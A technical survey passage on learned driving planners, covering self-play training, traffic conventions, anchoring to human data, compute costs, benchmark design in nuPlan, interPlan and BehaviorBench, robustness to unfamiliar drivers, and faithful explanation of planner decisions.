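Sisask and colleagues had the least success. They tried to reproduce Gigaflow's approach with open software and a single GPU, but their two policies scored 29 and 30 on a set of CARLA routes where Gigaflow scored 93. The policies had a tenth as many weights as Gigaflow's and trained on far less driving, 57 years for one and 630 for the other. The first, built on a transformer network, hit other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow but lost most of its points by breaking traffic rules and taking wrong turns.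 More training might have closed some of the gap, but *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) finds that even 100 billion steps of self-play are not enough to prepare a policy for other kinds of traffic.

### Conventions that people do not share

The Tartu policies had no reward for stopping at stop signs, and they learned to stop only when another vehicle was approaching. Sisask and colleagues watched 117 violations. In 62% there was nobody to yield to, in 24% the policy yielded but stopped in the wrong place, and the remaining 14% were dangerous. Stopping only for approaching vehicles is efficient when every vehicle runs the same policy, but a human driver who expects every car to stop may pull out in front of one that doesn't.

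The merge table shows why such habits can persist however long training runs. Its two non-random equilibria differ only in which car goes first. Copies of one policy spend as much time on the ramp as on the main road, so their average cost is 1.5 under either convention, the mean of 0 and 3. The reward therefore doesn't favour the human convention, in which the main-lane car goes first. If training settles on the ramp car going first, the policy will merge perfectly with its copies but incur a cost of 100 when it meets a person using the human convention.

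In a two-player game like chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy does at least as well against a stranger as against a copy of itself. Driving is partly a game of coordination, so this guarantee doesn't apply. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that an agent rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to do so in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Engineers can add reward terms until the driving looks normal, but they have to identify every convention themselves.

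Anchoring takes the conventions from data instead. In SPACeR, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, first train a reference model, π_ref, to predict human driving. During self-play, each action then earns

r = r_task + α log π_ref(a | s),

so actions that people rarely take lose reward. Training also subtracts a penalty, β D(π ‖ π_ref), where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

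D(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / π_ref(a)), summed over the actions a.

Suppose the reference model predicts that people on a ramp yield 95% of the time in this situation. A policy that always yields then has a divergence of log(1/0.95), or about 0.05, while one that always goes has a divergence of log(1/0.05), or about 3.0. If the two conventions earn the same task reward, even a small β is enough to make yielding the better choice. With a very large β, the method would become imitation again.

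On a Waymo realism test, SPACeR raised plain self-play's score from 0.710 to 0.741, while the best imitation model scored 0.766. The SPACeR policy has only about 65,000 weights and simulates traffic nine times as fast as the imitation model on the same GPU.

Cornelisse and colleagues asked how much human data an anchor needs. They reversed the divergence, so that it penalises a policy for neglecting actions that people do take, and used a bare reward of +1 for arriving and −1 for crashing or leaving the road. They then placed each policy among replayed human drivers in 10,000 new scenes. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which it caused a collision:

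| Human driving data | Imitation alone | Self-play with anchor |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | – | 2.1 (no anchor) |
| **10 minutes** | 25.0 | 1.4 |
| **30 minutes** | 12.5 | 0.7 |
| **3 hours** | 6.9 | 0.6 |
| **30 hours** | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| **52 days** | 1.6 | – |

Half an hour of data cut these collisions by two-thirds, and more data helped little. In one example, the unanchored policy drives through a narrow gap while the anchored one waits for the others to pass. However, the anchored policy left the road in 1.4% of scenes, compared with 0.6% for the unanchored one. The demonstrations came only from the vehicles that recorded the dataset, which may drive more carefully than the traffic around them. Because replayed drivers cannot respond, the test shows that the policy fits in around people but not that people would understand its moves.

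An anchor may not be necessary. SHRED used no human demonstrations and scored higher for realism than earlier anchored methods. But realism scores measure whether traffic looks statistically normal, and a policy could score well and still choose the wrong convention in the few merges where the choice matters.

### From exact positions to camera images

All these policies train on exact positions and speeds, but a real vehicle receives camera images. One solution is to keep the policy and have the vehicle's perception software supply the positions, as Xiaomi does on its test fleet. Another is to use the policy as a teacher for a second network that works directly from images.

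Reinforcement learning from images is possible but slow. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, built Gigapixel, a simulator that draws road users as plain boxes from the driver's point of view. It runs at 50,000 agent-steps a second on one GPU, a small fraction of TerraZero's rate. *Pictura* (2026) describes a similar simulator. Because large image networks add even more computation to each step, Rowe and colleagues use reinforcement learning only for the teacher and train the student with DAgger. The student drives every car in the simulator, and the teacher supplies the trajectory each car should have followed. This removes the main burden of DAgger, which is getting labels from an expert, because the expert here is a small network that can label millions of situations. Rowe and colleagues then adapt the student's image-processing layers to real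 photographs.

The student scored 38.5 in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets from photographs, compared with 35.7 for the same type of network trained on human trajectories. On the hardest group of scenes, however, the network trained on human trajectories did better, scoring 32.5 against the student's 21.6.

DriveZero's student trains without a simulator by imitating the teacher's trajectories for recorded scenes. This initially worked slightly worse than imitating human drivers, scoring 93.6 against 93.9 on the NAVSIM test. The student's score rose above the human-trained result, to 94.4, only when the Xiaomi team also used the teacher to generate trajectories for other routes through the same scenes. Recordings can't provide these trajectories because they contain only the route each driver took.

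### The cost of training

Training is a one-off cost per policy, and it varies widely. The figures for GPU-hours multiply the number of GPUs by the training time, and DriveRL's years of driving follow from its number of worlds and steps:

| | Hardware | Training time | GPU-hours | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gigaflow** | 8 GPUs | under 10 days | under 1,920 | 9,500 years |
| **DriveRL** | 96 GPUs | 21 hours | 2,016 | about 330 years |
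| **Tartu transformer** | 1 GPU | 8–10 days | 192–240 | 57 years |
| **Anchored self-play, Cornelisse and colleagues** | 1 consumer GPU | 15 hours | 15 | 63 years |

The GPUs differ in speed, so the comparison is rough. Even the large runs are affordable for a company. Gigaflow's whole run cost under $8,000 at public cloud prices, or less than $5 per million kilometres. These costs cover only the final run, not the failed attempts, and changing the reward usually means training again. Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned reward terms in Gigaflow, each of which took engineers' time.

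Image networks add training time. DriveZero's largest student network took another 38 hours on 16 GPUs, after a separate stage that ran about 1.6 billion images, counting repeats, through its image-processing part.

Training without demonstrations still requires data. DriveRL started its simulations from 922,703 recorded scenes, and TerraZero needs detailed maps of real cities. Imitation still needs the most data, as the 52 days of driving in the table of collisions show.

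### Fitting the network into a planning cycle

After training, the vehicle only has to run a forward pass, in which the input goes through the network once and an action or trajectory comes out. Each pass takes the same number of operations, so the network avoids the occasional very slow solves that made the standard deviation of ALGAMES's solve time five times its mean. Heavy traffic doesn't slow the network down much, because the input has a maximum size. DriveRL, for example, accepts at most 96 road users and 256 pieces of map.

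The drawback of the limit is that the planner doesn't account for whatever doesn't fit. TerraZero's policy receives at most 20 other road users, all within 50 metres. A car approaching the ego vehicle from behind, and travelling 15 metres a second faster, enters that range only 3.3 seconds before it catches up.

A small policy takes negligible time to run. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that eight A100 GPUs made 7.4 million decisions a second with the Gigaflow policy. We can use this rate to calculate an upper bound on the computation per decision, though not the delay for one car, because it was achieved with huge batches. Each A100 can perform about 312 trillion low-precision operations a second, so one decision takes at most about 340 million operations. An onboard computer that managed a trillion operations a second would need about a third of a millisecond, plus overhead for starting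 each layer.

A diffusion planner runs part of its network once per round of noise removal, so planning time depends on the number of rounds. *DiffusionDrive* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cuts the rounds from twenty to two by starting from typical human trajectories with a little noise added instead of pure noise. It runs at 45 frames a second, or about 22 milliseconds per plan, on an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card.

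Vision-language-action models, which take in images and text and produce driving actions, are slower because they are much larger and may write out their reasoning first. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) reports that the model, later renamed Alpamayo 1, took 99 milliseconds per plan on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a workstation graphics card.

| | Time per plan | Hardware | Share of a 100 ms cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
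| **Gigaflow policy** | about 0.3 ms (estimate) | a trillion operations a second | 0.3% |
| **DiffusionDrive** | 22 ms | RTX 4090 | 22% |
| **Alpamayo-R1** | 99 ms | RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell | 99% |

The first row is not directly comparable with the other two because Gigaflow's policy needs perception software to find the other cars, while DiffusionDrive and Alpamayo-R1 start from sensor data. Alpamayo-R1 fits into the cycle but leaves only a millisecond for everything else, including any safety check. When a model writes text, its running time also depends on the text's length, because each extra word requires another pass through part of the network. The general-purpose models that took a median of 4.9 seconds per command in *DrivingBench* would miss 48 cycles in a row.

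A small policy leaves much of the planning cycle free, so the planner can use some of that time to check alternatives. DriveRL has an optional search that samples up to 64 first actions, simulates each for five steps and switches to the best one if it is clearly better than the policy's choice. This raised the nuPlan average from 93.01 to 93.57. The candidates run in parallel, but the five steps have to run one after another, so the search takes several times as long as a single forward pass. The simulated cars around the vehicle keep their current turn and acceleration, so the search cannot account for one of them making room.

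## Testing a learned planner against unfamiliar drivers

A planner that merges well among its training partners may do badly when the car on the main carriageway behaves differently. Engineers call any difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it meets a distribution shift. The shift can come from the planner's own mistakes, such as the half-metre drift that no recorded driver made. It can also come from other drivers who brake later, leave smaller gaps or wait longer than those in training. To test a planner against unfamiliar drivers, an engineer would:

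1. Freeze the network's weights.
2. Place the ego vehicle in recorded scenes that played no part in training.
3. Let the planner drive while a simulator moves the other vehicles.
4. Score the drive for crashes, progress and comfort.
5. Repeat the same scenes with other kinds of drivers.

Most benchmarks leave out the last step, and some tests leave out the driving as well.

### Comparing plans with recordings

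In an open-loop test, the planner receives a recorded moment and returns a trajectory, which software compares with the one the human drove. The usual measures are the average distance between the two trajectories over all the points and the distance at the last point. The ego vehicle never follows the planned trajectory, so the test can't show where that plan would have led.

If the recorded driver on the ramp merged behind the other car and the planner merges in front, the two trajectories might be 30 metres apart after five seconds, so the planner scores badly for a good merge. A plan that stays within a metre of the recording but clips the other car's bumper scores well.

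*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024), which describes nuPlan, scored planners both ways. UrbanDriver, a network trained to imitate people, scored 90 out of 100 in the open-loop test but 67 in reactive traffic. A planner that only applied the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) scored 30 in the open-loop test and 76 in reactive traffic. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) lists a more extreme case, PDM-Open, a network that receives only the ego vehicle's own motion and the centre line of its route. Without any information about other cars, it scores 86 in the open-loop test but 55 in reactive traffic.

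*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published results for eight planners. Distance from the recording has no reliable correlation with closed-loop driving. Multiplying three other open-loop scores, for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress, ranked the planners in nearly the same order as a closed-loop test did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But eight planners are a small sample, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends treating such scores as proxy evidence and adding at least one closed-loop test with reactive traffic.

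### Replayed, rule-following and learned traffic

In a closed-loop test, the planner's actions change what happens next. nuPlan runs each scene for 15 seconds and uses a simple vehicle model to compute where the ego vehicle goes. The engineer must also choose what controls the other cars.

Replayed traffic follows the recording exactly. Its movements are real, but if the ego vehicle brakes where the recorded driver didn't, the car behind may hit it.

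Reactive traffic in nuPlan follows the IDM, which sets each car's acceleration as

dv/dt = a[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²].

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, s the gap to the vehicle in front and s\* the desired gap. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* uses settings similar to nuPlan's: a is 1 metre per second squared, v₀ is 15 metres per second, and s\* is 1 metre plus 1.5 seconds of travel when both vehicles have the same speed. A car doing 10 metres per second on an empty lane accelerates at 0.8 metres per second squared. It keeps accelerating while the ego vehicle edges towards it, because the formula includes only vehicles in the car's own lane. If the ego vehicle then enters the lane 8 metres ahead at the same speed, the gap is half the desired 16 metres, and the car brakes at 3.2 metres per second squared.

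An IDM driver ignores a vehicle seeking a gap but always gives way once the vehicle has moved into it. Hagedorn and colleagues warn that planners can exploit this passivity by driving aggressively.

Hagedorn and colleagues simulated traffic in nuPlan with SMART, a network trained on recordings. Every half-second, it uses the last second of the scene to pick each vehicle's next movement from a list of 1,024 typical ones. SMART cars react to vehicles in neighbouring lanes, change lanes and sometimes stop at the roadside. Over eight seconds, they strayed 0.75 metres from the recorded paths on average, compared with 9.6 metres for IDM cars. But to make the runs repeatable, Hagedorn and colleagues always used the most likely movement, which removes the unusual choices that matter most when testing a planner against unfamiliar drivers. SMART is also an imitation model, so it may behave oddly if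 the ego vehicle does something no recorded driver did.

### How nuPlan and interPlan score a drive

nuPlan's closed-loop score for a scene is a product of penalties multiplied by a weighted average. Four factors can cut the score to zero: a collision that is the ego vehicle's fault, leaving the road, driving against the traffic, and making almost no progress. The average gives a weight of 5 to keeping a safe time to collision, 5 to progress along the route, 4 to obeying the speed limit and 2 to comfort.

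Suppose the ego vehicle hangs back on the ramp and earns only 0.6 for progress, with full marks for everything else. Its score is

(5 × 1 + 5 × 0.6 + 4 × 1 + 2 × 1) / 16 = 0.875.

A planner therefore loses few points by hesitating, and most scenes require no negotiation. The Predictive Driver Model (PDM), the rule-based planner that cannot change lanes, scores 92 on Val14, the usual set of about 1,100 nuPlan scenes. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) examined the 51 scenes where PDM scored below 60. In 28 of them the simulation was at fault; for example, the ego vehicle started off the road or an IDM car ran a red light. Interacting better with other cars would not recover most of the points PDM lost.

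Hallgarten and colleagues built interPlan to make nuPlan harder. They took recorded scenes and added roadworks, crashed cars, parked vehicles, jaywalkers or a route that requires lane changes. The benchmark has 80 scenes, ten for each of eight situations. Some of the traffic is assertive and reacts to the ego vehicle only once that vehicle is fully in the lane. The score's weighted average also includes the share of required lane changes completed, and the score falls to zero if the vehicle gets stuck behind an obstacle. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) uses a later version with 335 scenes.

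PDM's score fell from 92 to 42, still the highest of the eight existing planners. In the lane-change scenes it scored 62 without ever reaching the required lane. A planner with a simple lane-changing rule reached it about half the time and crashed in a fifth of the scenes. That rule-based planner scored 71 in light traffic, 21 in medium traffic and 70 in heavy traffic, probably erratic largely because there were only ten scenes at each density. Engineers comparing planners on interPlan should look at lane changes and crashes separately, because a planner can still earn points in the total by staying put.

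### How the choice of traffic changes the ranking

Hagedorn and colleagues ran 14 planners through the same scenes with different traffic, and the table shows the scores of five. PlanTF and Diffusion Planner learned by imitation, while CaRL, from the 2025 paper *CaRL*, learned by reinforcement. The last two columns cover 280 scenes that are hard for PDM.

| | Val14, replay | Val14, IDM | Val14, SMART | Hard scenes, IDM | Hard scenes, SMART |
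|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **IDM planner** | 76 | 77 | 77 | 62 | 55 |
| **PDM** | 93 | 93 | 89 | 76 | 74 |
| **PlanTF** | 85 | 77 | 72 | 59 | 58 |
| **Diffusion Planner** | 90 | 83 | 78 | 68 | 63 |
| **CaRL** | 94 | 93 | 90 | 85 | 82 |

PlanTF beats the IDM planner by nine points with replayed traffic, ties with it with IDM traffic, and loses by five points with SMART traffic, although neither planner changed between the tests.

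Almost every planner scored lower in SMART traffic than in IDM traffic. Hagedorn and colleagues attribute this to IDM cars leaving large gaps and yielding early, which inflates planners' scores, especially those of learned planners. But scores often rose in scenes that depend on neighbouring lanes, where IDM traffic understates how well planners interact with other cars. In pick-up and drop-off zones, the IDM planner gained 12 points because SMART cars could respond to it from the next lane.

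CaRL held up best, leading PDM by eight points in the hard scenes with SMART traffic. It had learned by driving in nuPlan instead of copying recordings, but its training traffic was IDM. In interPlan's lane changes with SMART traffic, its score fell from 69 in light traffic to 49 in medium and 29 in heavy. In heavy traffic, switching from IDM to SMART lowered CaRL's score from 66 to 29 and the scores of two imitation planners from 61 to zero.

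Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners fail gradually and learned ones abruptly. PDM declined only from 62 to 46, which fits this conclusion, but its decline is smooth partly because it never attempts the lane change.

Results also depend on which learned traffic model is used. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the IDM with a diffusion model and reaches nearly the opposite result on the hard scenes. PlanTF's score rises from 60 to 73 and PDM's falls from 75 to 67, so the imitation planner overtakes the rule-based one. Replaying the recorded human trajectory, with no reaction to traffic, raises the score from 69 to 86 in *nuPlan-R* but lowers it to 64 among SMART cars. This may be because the diffusion cars stay closer to the recordings or make more room, either of which would help a planner that imitates recorded drivers. A ranking from one traffic model is therefore weak evidence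 of how planners handle unfamiliar drivers unless it holds under another model.

### A benchmark with eight kinds of traffic

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, published in May 2026, builds its benchmark, BehaviorBench, around this problem. It has 1,000 randomly chosen scenes from Waymo's recordings and 1,000 chosen for interaction. The selection favours scenes where other vehicles' paths cross the ego vehicle's, where collisions come within three seconds, and where the route needs a turn or lane change. Every planner drives the same scenes in eight kinds of traffic:

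- IDM cars, SMART cars and replayed recordings
- copies of the self-play policy under test
- aggressive, normal and cautious drivers, and a mixture of the three. All of these come from one further self-play network with different reward weights as input.

The score is zero if the ego vehicle causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal, so waiting is no longer an advantage. Otherwise, the score depends on how closely the vehicle follows the lane's direction and centre, and how comfortably it drives.

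The self-play planner trained for 10¹¹ agent steps of a tenth of a second each, or about 317 years of driving. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which each planner caused a collision. The hybrid combines PDM with the self-play policy.

| Traffic | Self-play, random scenes | Self-play, interactive scenes | PDM, interactive scenes | Hybrid, interactive scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copies of the self-play policy** | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
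| **Aggressive** | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **Mixed styles** | 1.5 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| **Normal** | 1.0 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| **IDM** | 1.4 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| **SMART** | 1.7 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| **Cautious** | 2.1 | 5.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| **Replayed recordings** | 9.5 | 21.2 | 3.1 | 14.6 |

In interactive scenes, the self-play policy caused 5 collisions in 1,000 among copies of itself and 40 in 1,000 among IDM cars. The replay figure overstates the danger because replayed drivers can't brake for anyone. But traffic does react in the other tests, and the policy still had more collisions in each test with unfamiliar drivers than among its copies.

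Cautious drivers gave the policy more trouble than aggressive ones, probably because they hesitate where the copies of itself in training would have gone. The policy trained with a light penalty for collisions and none for discomfort. The aggressive drivers' weights are close to that, while the cautious drivers' penalty for collisions is six times as high.

PDM's rates were low, but it also reached its goal only 25% of the time in interactive scenes with IDM traffic, compared with 80% for the self-play policy.

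More training did not close the gap. The collision rate among copies stayed near zero throughout training, while the rate among IDM cars remained about ten times higher and did not steadily improve. A more complex reward didn't help either. The simple reward covered only reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road. The complex one raised the collision penalty sixfold and added terms for comfort, lane-keeping and speed, and the gap between familiar and unfamiliar traffic grew. This makes sense because changing the reward doesn't change which drivers the policy trains with. When every copy follows the same reward, a more detailed one may only make the copies more alike.

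The hybrid generalised better. At each step, PDM proposes 15 trajectories. If all of them would crash, leave the road or make no progress, the planner takes the self-play policy's eight most likely actions, simulates each for a second and picks the best. This cut collisions in IDM traffic from 4.0% to 0.5% and gave the highest overall score in 15 of the 16 combinations of scenes and traffic. The vehicle reached its goal less often, in 67% of interactive scenes with IDM traffic. Collisions with SMART cars remained at 2.9%, perhaps because the one-second simulation keeps other cars at constant velocity.

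*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* also considers it effective to give each agent its own reward weights, as Gigaflow does, but notes that this took an enormous amount of training, as well as work to choose which weights to sample.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses a check called cross-play, which needs fewer resources. Engineers train the same policy twice from different random starting points and have the two versions drive together. If they collide more often than copies of one version do, each has learned conventions the other doesn't share. Like self-play, imitation learning needs such a check. Cornelisse and colleagues found that an imitation model trained on 52 days of driving crashed in 1.6% of scenes with replayed people but in 6% of scenes with copies of itself.

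### Which traffic rules emerged in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues' August 2026 attempt to reproduce Gigaflow fell well short of its scores. Because collision rates do not measure whether a policy follows the rules people expect, they also built scenes on their map of Tartu to test whether their transformer policy followed particular rules.

The policy had learned to turn from the correct lane. It started in the wrong lane in 128 scenes and failed to move over in only one of them. It usually changed lanes early and gradually for right turns, but for left turns it waited until one to three seconds before the turn, which would give a human driver behind it little warning.

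The policy did not learn to follow right of way. In 63 scenes, one car approached on a main road and another on a side road with a give-way line. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the scenes the main-road car yielded to the side-road car. When Sisask and colleagues hid the line from the policy, the outcome changed in only one scene. Both cars ran the same policy, so they could settle the order from positions and speeds alone, but a human driver on the main road would expect to go first.

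At crosswalks, the policy stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking, it stopped in 14%, drove across in front of the pedestrian in 15%, and passed behind in 71%. The policy sometimes yielded to pedestrians even though it was never rewarded for doing so, but passing close behind someone on a crosswalk isn't what the rule requires.

Other failures occurred because the policy relied on other drivers to cooperate. In the CARLA simulator, it sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another approached head-on. The policy's vehicle and the oncoming one braked in time but then stayed stopped. On scenes from Waymo's recordings with IDM traffic, the policy collided in 2.2% of cases, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow.

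Some apparent failures were disagreements between simulators. In about 84% of the red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed. Their training allowed this, but CARLA counts it as an offence. A fifth of 56 sampled failures on the Waymo scenes occurred because another vehicle appeared in front of or inside the ego vehicle. An engineer needs to watch recordings of failures before deciding what to retrain.

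### How a network adapts to a new driver

A game-theoretic planner adapts to an unfamiliar driver by revising its estimate of that driver's cost function. A learned planner's network weights stay fixed on the road, so it must be prepared for that driver beforehand in some other way.

The simplest case is interpolation. If training included cautious and aggressive drivers, the policy will probably cope with one in between. Randomised reward weights aim to cover such a range, but behaviour can vary less than the weights do. In the Tartu training, cars with a low penalty for leaving the road left it more often, but the rate stopped changing above a quarter of the maximum penalty, so three-quarters of the range produced much the same behaviour. Collisions depended on the least careful driver. Cars in the lowest tenth of collision penalties were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about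 19% of pairs include such a car.

A network can also learn to infer a driver's style from recent motion if it has memory and trains with drivers whose styles differ. The BehaviorBench policy has memory, but its training partners all drove alike, so it had no differences in style to learn from. The Tartu transformer receives only current positions and speeds, so it can't distinguish a car that has been slowing for the last second from one that has held its speed. Gigaflow's network has no recurrent memory either, according to Sisask and colleagues, so its robustness presumably doesn't come from identifying styles in this way.

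When a driver falls outside the trained range, the remaining option is to retrain the planner. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) improved a self-play policy by rewinding failed drives to an earlier moment and retrying them with the policy in a different style, from cautious to aggressive. If a retry still succeeds under fresh random conditions, training teaches the policy to drive that way in its normal style. This took a billion steps, 1% of the original training, and gave the best scores so far in all eight kinds of BehaviorBench traffic.

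*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* reports 1.7 million steps a second on eight GPUs. At that speed, a billion steps take about ten minutes, although finding and checking the retries may add to that. Retraining is quick enough to repeat often, but it produces a new network, which engineers must test again in every kind of traffic. Retraining also can't help with the driver now approaching the ramp.

Learned planners also perform worse in unfamiliar places. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained UrbanDriver only on data from Las Vegas and tested it in reactive traffic. It scored 57 in Las Vegas, 50 in Boston, 32 in Pittsburgh and 18 in Singapore, where people drive on the left.

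### How failure shows in a test

A learned planner can return a bad trajectory in an unfamiliar situation without any warning. Rowe and colleagues started two versions of the same network near the edge of a road, where the vehicle needed to make a slow, careful turn. The version trained by self-play slowed down and steered back to its lane, while the version trained by imitation steered too little and drifted off the road.

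BehaviorBench follows nuPlan's rules for assigning fault in a collision. A stationary ego vehicle is never at fault, and one hit from behind is at fault only if it was changing lanes. A planner that brakes sharply for no reason can therefore cause a rear-end collision without being found at fault. Human drivers often hit automated vehicles from behind, so an engineer should also count the collisions that the rules excuse, along with hard braking and time spent standing still.

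### Trials with people

None of the tests above has a person driving the other car. The few trials that do are small, mostly run in driving simulators, and rarely involve a learned planner.

*Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) describes a merging experiment in virtual reality. Participants drove against an automated vehicle in some runs and against each other in others, without always knowing which. The study compared how often the vehicles collided and how often the merging car went first. Pairs of people are a good standard because a planner could avoid every crash and still take turns in a way that people find strange.

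In *TGLD* (2025), 18 aggressive and 18 defensive drivers encountered an automated vehicle trying to change lanes in a simulator at Tsinghua University. These drivers cover the range of driving styles well, but the vehicle's planner was game-theoretic rather than learned.

*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) comes closest to testing a learned planner. In the study, 50 licensed drivers from New York met two automated vehicles at a virtual intersection. One vehicle never yielded, and the other used a network trained on encounters between people to decide when to yield and when to accelerate.

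Trials of this size can show who goes first and whether people understand the vehicle's movements, but they can't measure a low crash rate. If a planner crashed in 4% of encounters, as the self-play policy did among IDM cars, a trial with 50 people and one encounter each would still have a 13% chance of recording no crashes.

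## Explaining why a planner chose its trajectory

A crash rate shows how often a planner fails but not why it chose the trajectories that failed. Engineers, crash investigators and safety assessors all need to know why, but they need different kinds of explanation.

An engineer fixing a fault needs to know what to change. If the ego vehicle keeps stopping on the ramp, the engineer has to find out whether the cause is the forecast, the cost function or the solver, and whether correcting it would make other merges worse.

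To explain a single crash, an investigator needs to know what the software detected, what it predicted the other driver would do, which trajectories it rejected, and whether one different input would have prevented the crash. This requires logs complete enough to rerun the planner and get the same trajectory, including details such as the solver's starting guess or, for a diffusion planner, the initial random noise.

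An assessor deciding whether to approve a system needs explanations of the planner's choices that also hold for merges nobody has recorded. One sensible decision to yield proves little, because the assessor has to know in which traffic conditions the planner yields for the same reason, and how often it doesn't.

All three need a faithful explanation, one that reflects the computation that produced the trajectory. A plausible explanation only has to convince people. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces the distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg, who argue that language model researchers often confuse the two.

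### Explanations from a game solver

In the merge table, suppose the planner estimates a 30% chance that the human goes. The expected cost is then 100 × 0.3 = 30 for going and 3 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.7 = 4.4 for yielding, so the ego vehicle yields. It yields whenever that chance is above 5/102, or about 5%. The planner used every number in this explanation, and the whole cost of going comes from the collision penalty.

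An engineer can then change one assumption at a time and solve again. Any one of these changes would have been enough to make the ego vehicle go:

| Assumption | Value used | Value at which the ego vehicle goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance that the human goes** | 30% | below 4.9% |
| **Ego vehicle's cost if both go** | 100 | below 14.7 |
| **Ego vehicle's cost if both yield** | 5 | above 41.6 |

If the engineer thinks the ego vehicle should have gone, the forecast is the most likely source of the error, because nobody would set the cost of a collision below 15 when the cost of slowing down is 3. The engineer can also change the structure of the game so that the ego vehicle commits first and the human is certain to notice, in which case the vehicle goes.

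Solvers that handle full trajectories, such as ALGAMES, also produce multipliers. The multiplier on a limit measures how fast a driver's cost would fall as the limit loosens. If the multiplier on the minimum distance to the human's car is 4 per metre at some step, letting the ego vehicle come 10 centimetres closer at that step would lower its cost by about 0.4. A multiplier of zero means that slightly loosening the limit would not change the cost.

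These figures assume that the other drivers' plans stay fixed, so the engineer has to solve the game again to find out how everyone would respond. ALGAMES averaged 89 milliseconds to solve a three-car merge. At that speed, an investigator could test 1,000 altered versions of a crash in about a minute and a half.

### Where the game's explanation fails

The merge has two equilibria in which nobody randomises, one where the ego vehicle goes and one where it yields, so saying that the plans were in equilibrium doesn't explain why it yielded. The solver's starting guess can determine which equilibrium it finds, so the ego vehicle may have yielded because its previous plan did, a reason that appears nowhere in the costs. Having two equilibria also complicates the one-change-at-a-time test. If an engineer lowers the collision penalty and the vehicle then goes, the cause could be the lower penalty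 or a jump to the other equilibrium. Solving each version from several starting guesses helps to distinguish the two.

The human's weights can be ambiguous too. The engineer chose the ego vehicle's weights but has to estimate the human's by fitting a model to observed driving. Suppose the human has the costs in the merge table, and we double the cost of both yielding to 10 and raise the cost of both going to 197. The human's threshold is then 10/204, which is again 5/102, so a driver with either set of costs would make the same choice for every forecast. No recording of those choices could show how much the human minds waiting. Khakpour and colleagues found a similar problem in real recordings, which often left the weight on avoiding crossing traffic undetermined.

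An explanation can also report the planner's computation accurately but describe the traffic wrongly. In the earlier example of belief updating, the planner could assign a 94% probability that a cooperative driver with slow reactions was aggressive. The log would then record that the ego vehicle yielded to an aggressive driver. An engineer can still compare the 94% with what the driver did next and find that the planner's driver model lacks a reaction delay, but an assessor who takes the log as a description of the traffic will be misled.

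### Attention and saliency maps

A neural network has no payoff table, but a saliency map can score each part of its input by its influence on the output. The scores are often drawn as bright patches over a camera image. An attention map similarly shows attention weights, the numbers a transformer network uses to set how much each piece of information contributes to the next calculation.

A bright patch over the human's car looks like a good reason to yield. To test whether it is faithful, researchers change the input and compare the change in output that the map implies with the one that occurs. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives a standard measure, which Yeh and colleagues introduced under the name infidelity:

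infidelity = average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])².

Here x is the input, s(x) is the network's score for some output, such as yielding, I is a change to the input, and φ is the list of numbers in the map. If the map implies that deleting the human's car would lower the score for yielding by 0.5, but the score falls by only 0.1, that change contributes (0.5 − 0.1)² = 0.16. Lower values are better. The result depends on which changes the researcher tries, because a map that correctly predicts the effect of dimming a few pixels may be wrong about the effect of removing a whole car.

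A map that highlights sensible things is not necessarily more faithful to how the model made its decision. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) compares ways of training image models so that their explanations point to the intended evidence. The training improved the explanations' plausibility more consistently than their fidelity, and one method made the models more robust while lowering fidelity.

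Attention also doesn't reliably show what a trajectory depends on. *More Than Meets the Eye* (Song, Huai et al., 2025) examines a driving model that writes out its reasoning before its trajectory. While the model was producing the trajectory, 19% of the attention in its final layer went to the written reasoning and 2% to the images. But when Song and colleagues replaced the decision in a closely related model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, the planning score only fell from 92.56 to 92.39.

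### Predicted paths, cost maps and edited scenes

Some learned planners produce readable intermediate outputs, such as a predicted path for each nearby car or a cost map. A cost map is a grid that assigns a cost to each place on the road at each future moment. If the ego vehicle yields on the ramp, an engineer can check for a predicted path through the merge point or high costs there.

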